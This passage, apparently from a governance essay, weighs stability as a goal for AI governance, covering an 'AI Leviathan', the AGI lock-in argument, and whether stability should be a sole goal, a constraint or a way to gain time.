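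Convergence Analysis considers three candidates. In the first, states indefinitely ban AI above some threshold of capability, which would preserve options but require unprecedented cooperation. In the second, a single well-controlled AI system or AI-enabled agency, an "AI Leviathan", enforces security on everyone. In the third, defensive technologies stay permanently ahead of offensive ones, although people often can't tell in advance which technologies will favour defence. A reader suggested adding a balance among several AI powers maintained by mutual deterrence, and another replied that nobody could rely on such a balance to last as AI improved.

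Of the candidates, the Leviathan would do best on a simple test of stability, since no rival could challenge it. Convergence Analysis worries that, for a closely related reason, a mistake by the Leviathan's designers might be impossible to correct.

### The lock-in objection

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) examine the forces that brought down past regimes, such as foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and social or technological change that favoured new values. They argue that AGI could remove these threats and make it feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

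The argument has three steps. First, people can store a detailed record of an institution's goals digitally and copy it almost perfectly. Second, AI systems that understand the record can apply it to new situations. Operators can check these systems against the original record or restore an earlier version of them, so the goals need not drift as they do when one generation of officials trains the next. Third, an institution with overwhelming economic and military power can prevent outsiders and rebels from interfering.

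To illustrate the first step, suppose a single copy of a rule has a 1% chance of corruption each year. It will probably not survive a century intact. With three copies, and an annual check that restores any copy that differs from the majority, the chance of losing the rule falls to about 0.03% a year. With eleven copies, it is less than one in two billion. These figures assume that the copies fail independently. An enemy could destroy or alter all of them together, which is why the third step matters.

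Finnveden and colleagues make a claim about whether durable institutions are feasible, and some such institutions might be good. A permanent and effective ban on engineered plagues would be an enormous achievement. But stability as the overall goal does not distinguish such a ban from a permanent tyranny, as long as both remove any reason to strike first. It may even favour the tyranny, because independent countries and rebellious citizens can cause war as well as reform.

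A defender can reply that stability should be temporary and reversible. This is sensible, but it changes the goal. Freedom from the fear of a surprise attack can be permanent, because nobody wants governments to be able to bring that fear back. The defender wants people to be able to reverse the political order that comes with it: who controls the AI, which countries have a say and what the rules allow. Deciding which of these should stay open to change requires judging which might be wrong.

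The defender also has to say who may reverse the arrangement. If a treaty expires after twenty years unless governments renew it, governments can let it lapse, but people living under a tyranny still have no say. An expiry date can also cause instability, because a state that expects the treaty to lapse in year twenty has a reason to start preparing in year fifteen. Making the treaty harder to end would reduce this danger but bring back some of the risk of lock-in.

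### Sole goal, constraint or means of gaining time

Stability could be the sole goal of AI governance, a constraint on pursuing other goals, or a way to gain time. The arguments for order support some of these roles much more strongly than others.

Very little supports making stability the only goal. Bull and Williams both treated order as a condition for other things that people value. Gray gives coexistence a larger place, but his theory covers ways of life within societies as well as relations between armed states, so it involves much more than states having no reason to strike. Governments might still have reason to think only about war for now if it were far more dangerous than anything else, but that judgment about comparative risks would have to change if the danger from tyranny or uncontrolled AI grew.

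Bull's and Williams's arguments better support treating stability as a constraint. Under that constraint, a government could pursue prosperity, justice or leadership in AI as long as it did not give a nuclear rival a serious reason to strike first. If order is a precondition for everything else, it makes sense to protect it while disagreeing about the rest. A nuclear war could remove every alternative, which also supports the constraint.

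The constraint cannot be absolute, though, because almost any policy could slightly increase the risk of war. An absolute rule would also reward threats. If a state threatened to attack countries that sheltered its exiled critics, other governments would have to hand those critics over. Using stability in the narrow sense limits this problem. A rule against deploying weapons that could disarm a rival protects the rival from attack without giving it a veto over anything it finds provocative in other countries' politics. Governments would still have to decide how much extra risk a just cause is worth.

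People still disagree about what is good, and this is the best argument for using stability to gain time. In earlier work, MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would be safe from catastrophe and could debate what kind of future it wanted. This approach also takes account of the lock-in objection, because people should eventually be able to leave the present arrangement.

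But time is useful only if people learn or build something faster than danger accumulates. Suppose a standoff carries a 1% annual risk of a ruinous war, and launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of losing control of it. Suppose also that researchers can reduce the risk of losing control by three percentage points a year for five years and by half a point a year after that. Humanity's chance of avoiding both disasters is 80% if it launches now, 90% if it waits five years and 88% if it waits ten. In this example, the standoff is worth maintaining for five years but no longer.

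The number of years may also be a poor measure of the time available. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast, while people thought at their normal speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been very different and much riskier. If AI were speeding up everything else, five years of calm between the great powers might therefore not give their governments five years' worth of careful thought.

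Some agreements also become harder to reach over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an agreement to share power after AGI may be feasible only before an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid AI-driven progress in AI. One reason is that while governments don't know who will lead, each can see an advantage in protecting whoever comes second. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has less reason to agree. If governments in a standoff put off that negotiation because relations seem calm, they could miss the years in which they were most likely to succeed.
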